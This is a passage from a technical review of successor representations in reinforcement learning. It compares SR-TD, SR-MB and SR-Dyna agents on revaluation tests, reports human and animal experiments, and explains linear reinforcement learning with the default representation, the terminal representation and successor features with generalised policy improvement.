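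In the transition test, the agent explores for 10,000 steps and makes five trips from the start to a reward. The experimenters then block its route with a wall. They place the agent beside the wall and let it take one step, and repeat this 40 times. The TD rule updates only the row for the state the agent just left, so the row for the cell beside the wall changes, but the rows for the cells between the start and the wall still predict visits to the reward by the blocked route. SR-TD therefore walks up to the wall instead of taking the detour.

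The three-cell corridor shows the same fault. With γ = 0.5 and a random walk, the occupancy of the right end is 0.167 from the left end and 0.333 from the middle. Suppose a barrier now prevents the agent from going right from the middle, so both numbers should be zero. If the agent's only new experience is repeatedly stepping left from the middle, the middle's entry falls to 0.083, half of the left end's entry, and stays there. The left end's entry stays at 0.167 because the agent never takes a step from the left end. Walking back and forth would eventually correct both entries, but the test is whether the agent can choose correctly before doing so.

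In the policy test, the agent has already learned to collect a reward of 10 from one cell. It makes 20 more trips there, from two alternating starting points, and develops a habit of moving away from the bottom right corner. A reward of 20 then appears in that corner, and the agent learns about it by starting there, as before. SR-TD records the new reward correctly, but its table now describes an agent that almost never visits the corner. Multiplying the reward of 20 by an occupancy near zero adds almost nothing to the values near the start, so the agent goes to the reward of 10.

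Russek and colleagues checked whether these failures were due to a poor choice of learning rates or other settings. They found no settings that let an agent pass a test it had failed, although poor settings could make an agent fail a test it was capable of passing.

### Recomputing the table or replaying old moves

The second agent, SR-MB, keeps a one-step model and a record of how often it has chosen each action in each state. Before every decision, it combines them into the transition matrix T and recomputes M = (I − γT)⁻¹. Its 40 steps beside the wall change one row of T, and recomputing M updates every row that depends on that change, so SR-MB takes the detour. It still fails the policy test because T reflects its earlier tendency to move away from the corner.

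SR-MB could avoid this failure by computing M for the best policy instead of its habitual one, but it would have to use the rewards while building M. Russek and colleagues ruled that out because they were modelling the brain, where they suggest that one stage predicts future states and passes the result to a later stage that learns about rewards. The designer of an artificial agent can repeat policy evaluation and improvement with the new rewards, but that amounts to solving the whole planning problem again.

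SR-Dyna, the third agent, spreads this work over the time between decisions. Its table has a row for every pair of state and action, and it stores each move it makes. To update the table, it draws stored moves at random, favouring recent ones, and applies the TD rule to each as though it had just happened, except that it replaces the next action with whichever one now has the highest value. Rows near the corner begin to predict visits to the new reward, and further replay passes these predictions back toward the start. After replaying 10,000 moves, SR-Dyna passes the policy test.

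The table below also includes Dyna-Q, an older method that uses replay to update action values directly and has no table of occupancies.

| Agent | Reward test | Transition test | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD values with one step of lookahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR-TD | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-MB | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR-Dyna with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
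| SR-Dyna with too little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna-Q with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dyna-Q with too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Replay takes memory and computation. With 100 cells and up to four moves from each, SR-Dyna's table can have 400 rows and 160,000 entries, compared with 10,000 entries for SR-TD. Each replayed move adjusts a whole row, so 10,000 moves can require four million adjustments, and SR-Dyna must also find the best next action each time. After replay, SR-Dyna can choose quickly, whereas SR-MB has to compute before every decision. But if SR-Dyna has to act too soon after a change, it is no more flexible than SR-TD. Russek and colleagues replayed moves without considering how useful they were, and they expect larger environments to need better ways of selecting them.

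### Repairing the table after a blocked route

SR-MB recomputes the whole of M even if a blocked passage has changed only one row of T. A standard result in linear algebra, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the same answer with less work. Let i be the state beside the block, and let d be the new row i of T minus the old one, written as a column. The matrix to invert changes from I − γT to I − γT − γeᵢdᵀ, where eᵢ is a column with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The extra term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a "rank-one" change, and the corrected table is

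M_new = M + γ(Meᵢ)(dᵀM) / (1 − γdᵀMeᵢ).

Meᵢ is column i of the old table, which holds the occupancy of i from every starting state. The formula therefore changes each state's row in proportion to how much the agent expected to visit i from that state. If the agent could never reach i from a state, that state's row does not change.

In the corridor, i is the middle cell. Its row of T changes from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (1, 0, 0), so d is (1/2, 0, −1/2). Multiplying dᵀ by M gives (0.5, 0, −0.5), the middle's column of M is (0.667, 1.333, 0.667), and the denominator is 1. The correction subtracts 0.167 from the left end's occupancy of the right end and 0.333 from the middle's. Both become zero, even the left end's, which SR-TD could not correct from the middle. The correction adds the same amounts to the two cells' occupancy of the left end, where the agent will now spend that time.

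For a table of n states, this repair takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for ordinary matrix inversion. With 100 states, that is roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million. A wall that also blocks the agent's return changes a second row of T, and the agent can apply the formula again. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) similarly treats new barriers as separate terms added to a related map called the default representation. It associates these terms with border cells, neurons that fire when an animal is near a boundary.

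The repair doesn't change the policy. In the cells leading up to the wall, T still reflects the agent's habit of walking toward it, so the corrected M describes an agent that still does this. After a policy revaluation, no route has changed, so d is zero and the formula returns the old table. The formula could also register a new choice in one state, because that changes one row of T. But the agent would first have to work out which choices to change, and the formula doesn't help with that.

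### What a random-walk table can do here

SR-TD passed the latent learning test with a table learned from random exploration, but failed the policy test with one that had shifted toward the routes it usually took. An agent that keeps its random-walk occupancies fixed may therefore do better on the policy test. Suppose the agent first chooses between a left and a right junction, each leading to two ends. The rewards are 0 and 15 at the left ends, and 0 and 30 at the right ends. After training, the agent goes right and takes the 30, and if it is placed at the left junction, it takes the 15. Then the reward at the left end that had none rises to 45.

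Without discounting, the table for the practised policy still gives 15 for left and 30 for right, so the agent goes right. The random-walk table gives (45 + 15)/2 = 30 for left and (0 + 30)/2 = 15 for right, so the agent goes left and then takes the 45.

This works only because the average happens to be higher on the correct side. With other rewards, the agent can choose the wrong side, as in the two-step tree. Passing the usual policy test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan. A fixed random-walk table also doesn't help on the transition test, because its distant rows are as out of date as any others.

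Piray and Daw compared planners on a harder problem, a seven-level tree with two branches at every junction and random costs at every state. The random-walk SR was the shallowest planner. Their method, which uses the default representation, came close to the lowest possible cost even though it kept a uniform default policy throughout.

### How people cope with the same changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) gave people versions of these tests in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched two sequences of pictures. One ran through pictures 1, 3 and 5 to a reward of $10, and the other through 2, 4 and 6 to $1. The participants then saw only the later parts of the sequences, which had been changed. In the reward condition, picture 5 now paid $1 and picture 6 paid $10. In the transition condition, the rewards stayed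 the same, but picture 3 now led to 6 and picture 4 to 5. In both conditions, participants should switch their preference from picture 1 to picture 2, even though they have seen neither since the change.

People shifted their preferences more after the reward change than after the transition change. A full planner would handle both changes equally well and a model-free learner would handle neither, so no mixture of the two would produce this difference. But people's preferences still shifted far more after the transition change than in control games where nothing changed, so they adapted much better than an SR alone would allow.

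This pattern might only mean that people find new transitions harder to learn than new rewards. A second experiment, with 88 participants after exclusions, added a policy test to check this. Participants moved through a castle with two choices on the way to a reward, and the policy test changed only the size of a reward. If slow learning of transitions were the only problem, people should have done as well in the policy test as in the reward test. Instead, the odds of switching correctly were about 1.9 times as high after the reward change as after the policy change, and 2.2 times as high as after the transition change. The policy and transition tests did not differ reliably. Even after the transition change, the odds of switching were about ten times those in the control condition.

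Momennejad and colleagues explained the partial success as a blend of an SR with model-based planning, and suggested that replay might take the place of the planning. Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess (2019) showed in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* that an SR could achieve the same result without planning or replay. Their agent estimates how its errors in different entries of M are related, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing new evidence against uncertain estimates. In the picture task, its predictions of what follows picture 1 and what follows picture 3 have varied together, so when it sees picture 3 lead to picture 6, it also raises its prediction that picture 1 will lead to picture 6. The simulated agent, like the participants, adapted partly to the transition change. The method scales poorly to large mazes because it needs an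 n² × n² matrix for n states, which has 1,296 entries for the six pictures but 100 million for a hundred-cell grid.

### A larger study with a different result

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) tested 520 drinkers online to see whether an SR might underlie the habitual behaviour seen in addiction. Half of them had high-risk drinking habits. Half of each group looked for cash in a virtual apartment, and the other half collected drinks in a virtual bar. Each environment had ten states and four routes from the start. Participants had 24 learning trials, the first four of which made them try each route once. They then had nine trials that began partway along a route and revealed any change, followed by five test trials from the start without feedback.

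Low-risk drinkers in the apartment did well on the reward test but no better on the transition test than in a control condition. Unlike the castle players, they also did well on the policy test, with no significant difference from the reward test. A standard SR learned from their own choices can't explain the policy result, because they had taken the worst route on only about 1% of the learning trials before the policy change, too few for the SR to predict visits to the newly rewarded state.

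A random-walk SR can explain why participants passed the reward and policy tests but failed the transition test. Musial and colleagues simulated an agent that forms its SR table during the forced trials, when it sees every route equally often, and keeps the table fixed for the rest of the learning phase. The agent passed and failed the same tests. But they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it requires the agent to build the table from a single pass along each route. The usual one-step TD rule learns too slowly for that, so they suggest that people might first build a one-step model and convert it into an SR table, or use a learning rule that updates every earlier state on a route at once.

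A planner that learns new rewards quickly and new transitions slowly produces the same pattern. The castle experiment had counted against such a planner because people did badly on its policy test, but in this experiment they did well. Musial and colleagues still favour the random-walk SR, partly because it fits the choices better. The best-fitting models also include some model-free learning. Among these, a reduced version of the random-walk SR had an average fit score of 125.8, compared with 130.9 for the slow-transition planner, where lower is better. They call this only some evidence and say the data don't clearly distinguish the two.

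Their other argument is that participants responded faster in the transition test (552 milliseconds on average) than in the reward test (599 milliseconds). A planner would have to search in both tests, whereas an SR user whose values had not changed would face an easy choice. This argument seems weak, because a planner that had barely learned the new transitions would also face an easy choice, since its values would be nearly unchanged. In the picture experiment, people responded more slowly after the transition change, which would fit with extra planning by people who partly succeeded.

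Contrary to the hypothesis about addiction, high-risk drinkers showed no greater sign of using an SR than low-risk drinkers. The setting had more effect. In the apartment, the odds of changing route correctly were about 73 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, compared with about nine times as high in the bar. Both groups seemed to rely more on model-free values in the bar, so the same person may plan differently in different surroundings.

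### Rats, detours and habits of exploration

Evidence from animals about blocked routes is limited. Russek and colleagues describe the results of Tolman and Honzik's detour experiments as mixed. In several later studies, animals chose the shortest remaining route after finding their usual one blocked, but they had walked from the start to the barrier before they were tested. SR-TD can learn from such a walk, so those studies don't rule it out. The evidence from people is somewhat clearer. Russek and colleagues cite work by Simon and Daw in which SR-TD fitted people's choices in a changing maze worse than standard model-based learning did.

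Latent learning provides a different kind of evidence, since an SR should depend on how the animal behaved while exploring. Karn and Munn let rats explore a maze for several days before introducing food. Rats that were always removed from the future food location later learned the route faster than rats removed from arbitrary places, and both groups learned faster than rats that had not explored. In a water maze, Sutherland and Linggard found that rats shown the wrong location for a hidden platform were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them.

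Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced much of this with simulated agents that learn an SR with neural networks. The agents had 50 trials without a reward and then 50 with one. Those whose unrewarded trials ended at the future goal learned fastest, because their occupancies were already more like those of an agent that knew the route. Agents that explored freely or stopped at a wrong location generally still did better than agents that had not explored. A Dyna agent that learned action values directly did not show these differences between kinds of exploration.

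To imitate the time that rats spent shut in the goal box, Menezes and colleagues repeatedly replayed a move from the goal to itself, but not for the agents that explored freely. This replay inflates the occupancy of the goal. In the three-cell corridor, for example, staying at the right end after arriving raises its occupancy, measured from the middle, from 0.333 to 0.571. The agents failed to master the task without the replay, and some of the benefit of ending at the goal may come from it rather than from the route the agent took.

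Menezes and colleagues also added one-way doors that stopped agents from retracing their steps. SR agents that had explored with the doors could later learn the maze without them in trials limited to 500 steps, while SR agents that had explored without doors could not. Exploring with doors did not help the Dyna agent. Restricting an agent's movement during exploration can therefore improve its map for a particular purpose, but the map then describes movement under the restriction.

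### What the choices leave open

Several mechanisms can explain the same choices after a change. Full planning and SR-Dyna with plenty of replay both pass all three tests. Partial success after a transition change could come from a blend of SR and planning, limited replay, or linked updates like those Geerts and colleagues simulated. Even if people use an SR, researchers don't know how they acquire it. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have usually assumed one-step TD learning. That rule is too slow to explain a random-walk map after four forced trials.

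A failed test is also hard to interpret. In the ten-state task, a standard SR agent produced the expected mixture of passes and failures only if it discounted the future heavily. With weaker discounting, it failed every test, much as a model-free agent would.

Experimenters can separate some of these explanations by changing the conditions. Musial and colleagues propose giving people more trials with the new transitions. A planner that learns transitions slowly should then improve on the test, while an SR learner that never returns to the start should not. Russek and colleagues propose shortening rest periods or adding distractions. SR-Dyna should then still adapt to a new reward but not to a new route. Dyna-Q would no longer adapt to either, and a planner that searches when it chooses should depend less on rest beforehand.

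In rats, suppressing the bursts of brain activity that accompany replay during rest slows the learning of spatial tasks. But as Russek and colleagues point out, this would happen whether replay updates a table of occupancies or the action values themselves. A more informative experiment would be to suppress replay between a change and the test, then compare how well the animals cope with changed rewards, routes and policies.

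## Can a map built on a random walk still give optimal plans?

An agent that acts greedily on random-walk values can miss the best action. One remedy is to evaluate and improve the policy repeatedly. Linear reinforcement learning avoids this repetition by adding a penalty for departing from a default policy, usually the random walk. The optimal values of this altered problem follow from a single linear equation. Todorov developed the method in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* as a faster way to solve control problems, and Piray and Daw proposed it as a theory of how the brain plans.

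### Paying to depart from the default

Write π(a | s) for the agent's policy and π_d(a | s) for the default policy. In each state the agent receives

r(s) − λ Σ π(a | s) log[ π(a | s) / π_d(a | s) ],

with the sum running over the available actions. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the agent follows the default policy and positive otherwise, and λ sets its price in units of reward.

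Take the junction in the two-step tree, where one branch pays 1 and the other pays 0, and let λ be 1. An agent that always took the rewarded branch would pay a charge of log 2, or 0.693, and keep only 0.307. An agent that chose at random would pay no charge and keep 0.5 on average. The best compromise is to take the rewarded branch with probability 0.731, which earns 0.731, costs 0.111 and leaves 0.620. This net amount is the junction's soft value, and the general formula for it is

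λ log[ (exp(1/λ) + exp(0)) / 2 ].

The formula averages the exponentials of the rewards and then takes the logarithm. Exponentials give the larger reward more weight, so the result lies between the average and the maximum.

At the start of the tree, the agent compares the junction's soft value with the 0.75 on the right. Its best policy is again a compromise, choosing each action with probability proportional to π_d(a | s) exp(v/λ), where v is the soft value of the state the action leads to. The table shows how the plan depends on λ.

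| λ | Soft value of the junction | Chance of going left | Average reward, before the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 49% | 0.639 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 47% | 0.741 |
| 0.25 | 0.831 | 58% | 0.885 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 86% | 0.965 |

As λ grows, the junction's soft value falls toward the random-walk average of 0.5, and the agent behaves more like a random walk. As λ shrinks, the soft value approaches the maximum of 1, and it exceeds the right-hand reward when λ drops below about 0.41. An agent that chose greedily using the soft values would then go left every time and collect the full reward of 1.

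### The default representation

Suppose that actions have certain outcomes and that each action in a state leads to a different next state. Substituting the best policy into the equation for the optimal value v\* gives

exp(v\*(s)/λ) = exp(r(s)/λ) Σ T(s, u) exp(v\*(u)/λ),

where T holds the transition probabilities under the default policy and u runs over the possible next states. The usual equation for optimal values takes a maximum over actions in every state, but here the maximum has disappeared. If we treat exp(v\*/λ) as the unknown, the equation is linear. The values of the terminal states, where the task ends, are simply their rewards, so the agent can solve for all the others at once. For λ = 1, the solution is

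exp(v\*) = M P exp(r).

M here is the default representation (DR), not the SR. P holds the probability of stepping from each non-terminal state straight into each terminal state under the default policy, r lists the rewards of the terminal states, and v\* lists the optimal values of the non-terminal ones. For any other λ, both v\* and r are divided by λ. The DR itself is

M = (D − T_N)⁻¹,

where T_N is the part of T that covers moves between non-terminal states, and D is a diagonal matrix with the entry exp(−r(s)/λ) for each non-terminal state s.

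In the two-step tree, the start and the junction have no reward of their own, so D is the identity matrix and M is the random walk's undiscounted occupancy of those two states. The product MP gives the probability that a random walk finishes at each end:

| From | Right end (0.75) | Rewarded branch (1) | Unrewarded branch (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Junction | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

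If the agent multiplies the junction's row of the table by the rewards, it gets the random-walk value of 0.5. If it multiplies the same row by the exponentials of the rewards and takes the logarithm, it gets the soft value of 0.620.

Because M and P don't depend on the terminal rewards, the agent can plan for new ones with another multiplication. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) compares the work of solving the linear equation to half a round of policy evaluation and improvement. The agent needs to do only one evaluation.

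M differs from plain occupancy because it depends on the rewards along each route. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) shows that M(s, s′) is a sum over all routes from s to s′. Each route contributes its probability under the default policy times exp(total reward/λ). The SR is the same kind of sum, with γ raised to the number of steps in place of the exponential. If every step has the same reward −c, the two tables therefore differ only by a constant factor when γ = exp(−c/λ). With c = 1 and λ = 1, γ is 0.37, which is very heavy discounting.

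### How close the plans come to optimal

Todorov's original paper shows that with a random-walk default and A actions in each state, the charge can't exceed λ log A per step. The agent can always follow the best route and incur the full charge, so its best policy in the altered problem gives up at most λ log A of reward for each step of that route. A small enough λ makes the loss negligible.

Piray and Daw tested their method on a seven-level tree in which each state cost between 0 and 10, repeating the simulation 100 times with new costs. Their method came close to the lowest possible cost. The rival planners maximised over the next one to six choices and averaged over the rest, with the random-walk SR maximising over only one. Because λ was 1, the charge for departing from the random walk was at most 0.69 at a two-way junction, which is small beside state costs of up to 10.

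They also computed a DR for a ten-by-ten maze with 20 blocked cells and a cost of 1 per step. To plan toward a given cell, they made it terminal, which changes one row of the matrix, and applied the kind of correction used to repair a table after a route is blocked. The planned routes between all pairs of cells matched the shortest routes exactly.

The maze is weaker evidence for the DR than the tree, because a random-walk SR could have found the same routes. With one goal and equal step costs, exp(v\*/λ) is proportional to the random-walk value of the goal with γ = exp(−c/λ), so both methods rank neighbouring cells in the same order. In the earlier maze with a side room, random-walk values led to the longer route at γ = 0.99 and the shorter one at γ = 0.9. These discount factors correspond to a λ of about 99.5 and 9.5 times the step cost, and greedy choice on soft values would also wrongly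 take the longer route at the higher λ.

The DR has an advantage over the SR when goals differ in worth. Suppose each step costs 1, and the agent can walk one step to a reward of 1 or three steps down a one-way corridor to a reward of 5. After costs, the first option is worth 0 and the second is worth 2. With an SR at γ = 0.37, the goals are worth 0.37 and 0.25, so the agent would choose the smaller reward by mistake. In the DR calculation, their weights are exp(1 − 1) = 1 and exp(5 − 3) = 7.4, so the agent would choose the larger reward. A small λ therefore suppresses the random walk's detours without making the agent undervalue distant rewards.

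Linear reinforcement learning also passed the policy revaluation test, whether the default policy was uniform or the one learned before the rewards changed. But Piray and Daw point out that a random-walk SR passes their version of the test too.

Todorov (2009) tested the method on a much larger problem, a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. The default was a random walk along the links, and the step cost was 40 times λ, the weight on the charge (equivalent to a step cost of 1 with λ = 0.025). The estimated distances to a chosen router were all less than one step too long, so rounding them down gave the exact distances. The calculation was about five times as fast as dynamic programming, the exact method Todorov used for comparison.

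### The pull of the default policy

At any λ above zero, the default policy still influences the plan. In one of Todorov's examples, two states are equally far from a goal. In one state, every available move lies on a shortest route, so the agent can move at random without penalty. In the other, it has to avoid some moves, which incurs a penalty of 0.6. The soft values therefore favour states with several good routes to the goal. This is useful if the agent sometimes slips, but otherwise it is a bias.

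How the actions are defined matters less than it does for random-walk values. In the three-cell corridor, for example, adding a second action that leads left has the same effect on the agent's choice between the ends as adding λ log 2 to the value of going left, and this effect disappears as λ approaches zero. However, the agent can never take an action that has zero probability under the default policy, because the penalty would be infinite.

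The default policy can also be a habit. Piray and Daw trained one over 1,000 episodes in a simulated four-room building with the goal in one room. The agent did better with the trained default than with a uniform one when they moved the goal within that room, but worse when they moved it to another room, because the agent tended to enter the old room first. They suggest that human habits work this way and that a large enough reward can overcome them.

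Evidence from rats suggests that the brain keeps a map independent of current behaviour. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. Derdikman and colleagues found that walls forming a hairpin maze changed the firing patterns, but training rats to run the same hairpin path in an open room did not. A successor representation (SR) that tracked the rats' behaviour should have changed in both cases. The result fits a default representation (DR) with a fixed default policy and a fixed random-walk SR equally well.

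### Where the linear equation gives the wrong answer

The derivation assumes the agent can choose its next state. Piray and Daw extend the method to uncertain outcomes by first solving the problem as if the agent had this control, then picking actions whose outcomes come closest to the desired ones. The extended method works in a common laboratory task in which each first action leads to its usual destination 70% of the time.

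They also give a task where it fails. One action leads to a state where every choice gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, so the state's expected value is 0. The other action leads to a state with a higher expected value. Linear reinforcement learning chooses the first action because its equation assumes the agent can control which reward it gets. With λ = 1, the soft value of the first state is 9.3, and reducing λ brings it closer to 10. The SR averages over the random walk and, unlike the DR, gives the correct value of 0 in this case.

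Todorov handles uncertain outcomes differently, by constructing default transitions and state costs that give each real action the same cost as in the original problem. In a simulated machine-repair task with 100 levels of wear, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than optimal, compared with 64% for a random policy. But Todorov had no general bound on the error, and the default transitions are chosen to make the costs match, so they need not be a random walk.

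The solution above also needs terminal states, so an agent that has to visit several goals in sequence must treat them as separate episodes or include some of them as ordinary states with rewards. Todorov derives other linear equations for tasks with a fixed number of steps and for average cost per step. The equation for discounted rewards is not linear, so designers who normally use a discount factor would have to replace it with step costs.

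A blocked route makes a DR out of date, as it does an SR, so the agent has to correct the table. But a corrected DR is more useful than a corrected SR, because the agent can compute a new optimal policy from it without first working out which of its old choices to change.

Very small values of λ cause numerical trouble. On the router map, the farthest nodes were 15 steps away. At a step cost of 40, the calculation involves numbers around exp(−600), which double-precision arithmetic can still represent. It rounds anything below about exp(−745) to zero, so a step cost of 50 is too high for a 15-step route. Todorov tried costs from 25 to 70 and found errors only near the two ends of that range. Large positive rewards can instead make the exponentials too big for the computer to represent, and Piray and Daw had to raise λ to 10 in one simulation for this reason.

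### Learning a map that includes costs

Tse and colleagues developed the DR for machine learning, where few researchers had used it. They derived a TD rule for learning it from experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates each entry in the row for s:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [ exp(r/λ)(1{s = j} + M(s′, j)) − M(s, j) ].

If s′ is terminal, its row already holds its exponentiated reward. The rule is the same as the SR's, except that exp(r/λ) replaces γ and also multiplies the current visit. The moves must come from the default policy, or the agent must correct for the difference.

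Tse and colleagues tested the table in four grid worlds where each step carried a penalty of 1, certain tiles carried a penalty of 20, and the shortest route to the goal crossed those tiles. With λ = 1.3, one such tile multiplies a route's weight by about two ten-millionths, so states beyond it look very far away. They took the table's top eigenvector, a list of one number per state that captures the table's strongest overall pattern, and gave a learning agent a small extra reward for moving to states that scored higher on this list. Over 50 runs in each environment, agents guided by the DR learned to go around the high-penalty tiles and earned more reward than agents guided by the SR, which were drawn to the shortest route.

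Without the low-reward tiles, the DR and SR agents performed about equally well. This agrees with a theorem in the paper that the DR and SR tables have the same eigenvectors if every state has the same negative reward. The extra information in the DR is useful only when some routes have a lower total reward than others of the same length.

In another experiment, agents used the eigenvectors to find longer sequences of moves for exploring. Agents with the DR visited slightly fewer states than those with the SR but lost much less reward. For simplicity, Tse and colleagues trained the DR on these sequences as though they had come from the default policy, so the learned table no longer described a pure random walk.

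The DR is less flexible than the SR when the reward at a non-terminal state changes. Those rewards are built into M, so the agent has to correct or relearn the table. Tse and colleagues also ran into rounding errors, which they eliminated by raising λ from 1 to 1.3 and using a slower, high-precision arithmetic library. They expect the problem to be worse in complicated environments with long tasks. All of their experiments used tables rather than neural networks.

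### Storing only the routes to the ends

To plan with the DR, the agent also needs to know P. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the product MP directly, which they call the terminal representation (TR). For the two-step tree, the TR is the two-row table shown earlier. The TR has one column per terminal state, so a maze with 100 non-terminal cells and four goals needs 400 entries, versus 10,000 for the non-terminal part of the DR. Each column gives the exponentiated optimal values for a task in which only that goal is available and its reward is 0. To plan for any mixture of goal rewards, the agent multiplies each column by exp(r/λ), where r is that goal's reward, and adds the results.

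The TR is a special case of an earlier method from Tse and colleagues, which learns a similar product for arbitrary features of the terminal states. In a four-room maze with four goals whose rewards kept changing, the TR did as well as that method. Both outperformed successor features, which combine policies the agent has already learned. This comparison is the most relevant to planning, but the task suits the TR because only terminal rewards changed.

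Esterhuysen and Jonsson also guided a learning agent with columns of the TR instead of the DR's top eigenvector. The results were the same, and they did not need to compute an eigenvector. The original environment for their exploration experiment had no terminal states, so they changed it to make its four goals end the episode and gave them rewards from 1 to 4.

Both papers also tested the tables as a way to encourage exploration in RiverSwim and SixArms, two small environments where the largest rewards are hard to find. While an agent is still learning a table, the size of a row indicates how often the agent has visited that row's state, so the agent can use row size to give itself a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The figures below are total rewards in thousands. Sarsa is a standard TD method for learning action values.

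| Method | RiverSwim (Tse and colleagues) | RiverSwim (Esterhuysen and Jonsson) | SixArms (Tse and colleagues) | SixArms (Esterhuysen and Jonsson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa alone | 25 | 23 | 265 | 276 |
| With SR bonus | 1,206 | 98 | 1,066 | 678 |
| With DR bonus | 2,964 | 2,933 | 3,518 | 3,127 |
| With TR bonus | – | 2,906 | – | 2,443 |

The DR beat the SR in both papers, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Esterhuysen and Jonsson reused Tse and colleagues' settings, yet their SR agents earned less than a tenth as much in RiverSwim. In any case, the agents in these experiments used the tables to measure novelty rather than to plan.

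The TR saves space by leaving out where the agent goes on the way to a goal. The designer has to know in advance which states count as goals. The TR also lacks the column of M that the one-row correction needs, so if a route is blocked or a new goal is added, the agent would have to relearn the table or keep the full DR as well.

### Telling the planners apart

Finding a random-walk table inside an agent would not show that the agent chooses as a random-walk planner does. We would also need to know whether it multiplies the table by the rewards or by their exponentials, and in the second case how large λ is. Varying the right-hand reward in the two-step tree would also help distinguish these cases. A plain random-walk planner switches sides when that reward is 0.5, whereas an agent that uses the same table with λ = 0.25 is equally likely to go either way at 0.831, and its preference changes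 gradually around that point. With λ = 10 the balance point is 0.512, so the agent's average preference would be hard to distinguish from that of a random-walk planner with noisy choices.

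## How do neural networks reuse learned occupancy for new rewards?

The maps described so far are tables with a row and a column for every state, which is practical for a small maze. But a robot whose state consists of ten measurements, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states, so its table would need 10²⁰ entries. The robot would also enter most of those states once or never, leaving it too little experience to fill in their rows. For large environments, researchers instead train neural networks, which apply what they learn in one state to similar states and predict a short list of numbers in place of a full row of occupancies.

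### Predicting features instead of states

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step the agent takes by d numbers called features, written φ. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, where w lists how much each feature is worth in the current task. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of future features for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy:

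ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | s, a ],

where φₜ holds the features of the t-th step. The weights are the same at every step, so they can come outside the sum, which gives

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise, ψ is a row of the successor representation. If there are fewer features, a network with d outputs per action can learn ψ by the usual TD rule, using the features in place of the reward. When the reward changes, the agent keeps ψ and only has to find the new w, which it can do by ordinary regression of observed rewards on the features.

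Suppose an animal stands at a fork. The left path leads in one step to some food, where the episode ends. The right path leads first to water and then, one step later, to a different patch of food. The features are food and water, and γ is 0.9. Going left gives ψ = (1, 0) and going right gives ψ = (0.9, 1). The animal can now compare the paths for any combination of needs:

| Situation | w (food, water) | Q for left | Q for right |
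|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hungry and somewhat thirsty | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Hungry, and the water is foul | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.1 |

### Rewards that the features cannot express

Now suppose the food on the left is still worth 1, but the food on the right has spoiled and is worth −1. Both patches have the features (1, 0), so no choice of w can give them different rewards. Regression sets the weight for food to the average reward over the animal's visits. If the data contain three visits to the right patch for every visit to the left one, that weight is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Going left then has an estimated value of −0.5 and going right −0.45, so the animal goes right and gets −0.9, when going left would have earned 1.

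More experience of the same kind would not help, because ψ is already exact and w is the best fit. The animal needs a feature that differs between the two patches. If the reward lies in the span of the features, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals it everywhere, regression recovers it exactly, as *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes. But d features span at most d dimensions, while the possible rewards in an environment with n states span n.

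Researchers have tried at least two ways around this limit. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) discusses features that depend on a precomputed, coarser description of the task, so that the numbers describing a task are no longer a linear function of the reward. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) keeps its features fixed but joins behaviours learned for different weights to approximate a policy that the features alone would not produce.

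### Choosing among stored policies

Successor features also describe a particular policy, a problem the fork avoided because neither path offered any further choices. Changing w re-evaluates the old policy for the new task but does not improve it, which is why an ordinary SR fails the policy revaluation test. Barreto and colleagues therefore store ψ for several policies, each learned for an earlier task, and choose the action with the highest value under any of them:

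π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w.

In generalised policy improvement (GPI), the agent compares its stored policies in each state and takes the action with the highest value for the new reward under any of them. With exact values, the resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy. It can also be better than all of them, since the agent may follow one policy in one room and another in the next.

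Suppose the two-step tree has one feature for each of its three ends. If the agent has stored a policy that goes left and then takes the branch that now has a reward of 1, going left has a value of 1 under that policy, and the agent correctly chooses it over the 0.75 on the right. But if every stored policy takes the other branch at the junction, the agent assigns going left a value of 0 and goes right. GPI takes a maximum over the stored policies instead of averaging over later choices, but it considers only what each of those policies would do. If the agent can reach a reward only by following one stored policy and then switching to another, that reward adds nothing to the value of either policy.

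Barreto and colleagues also bound how much the agent can lose, compared with the best policy for the new task:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε ).

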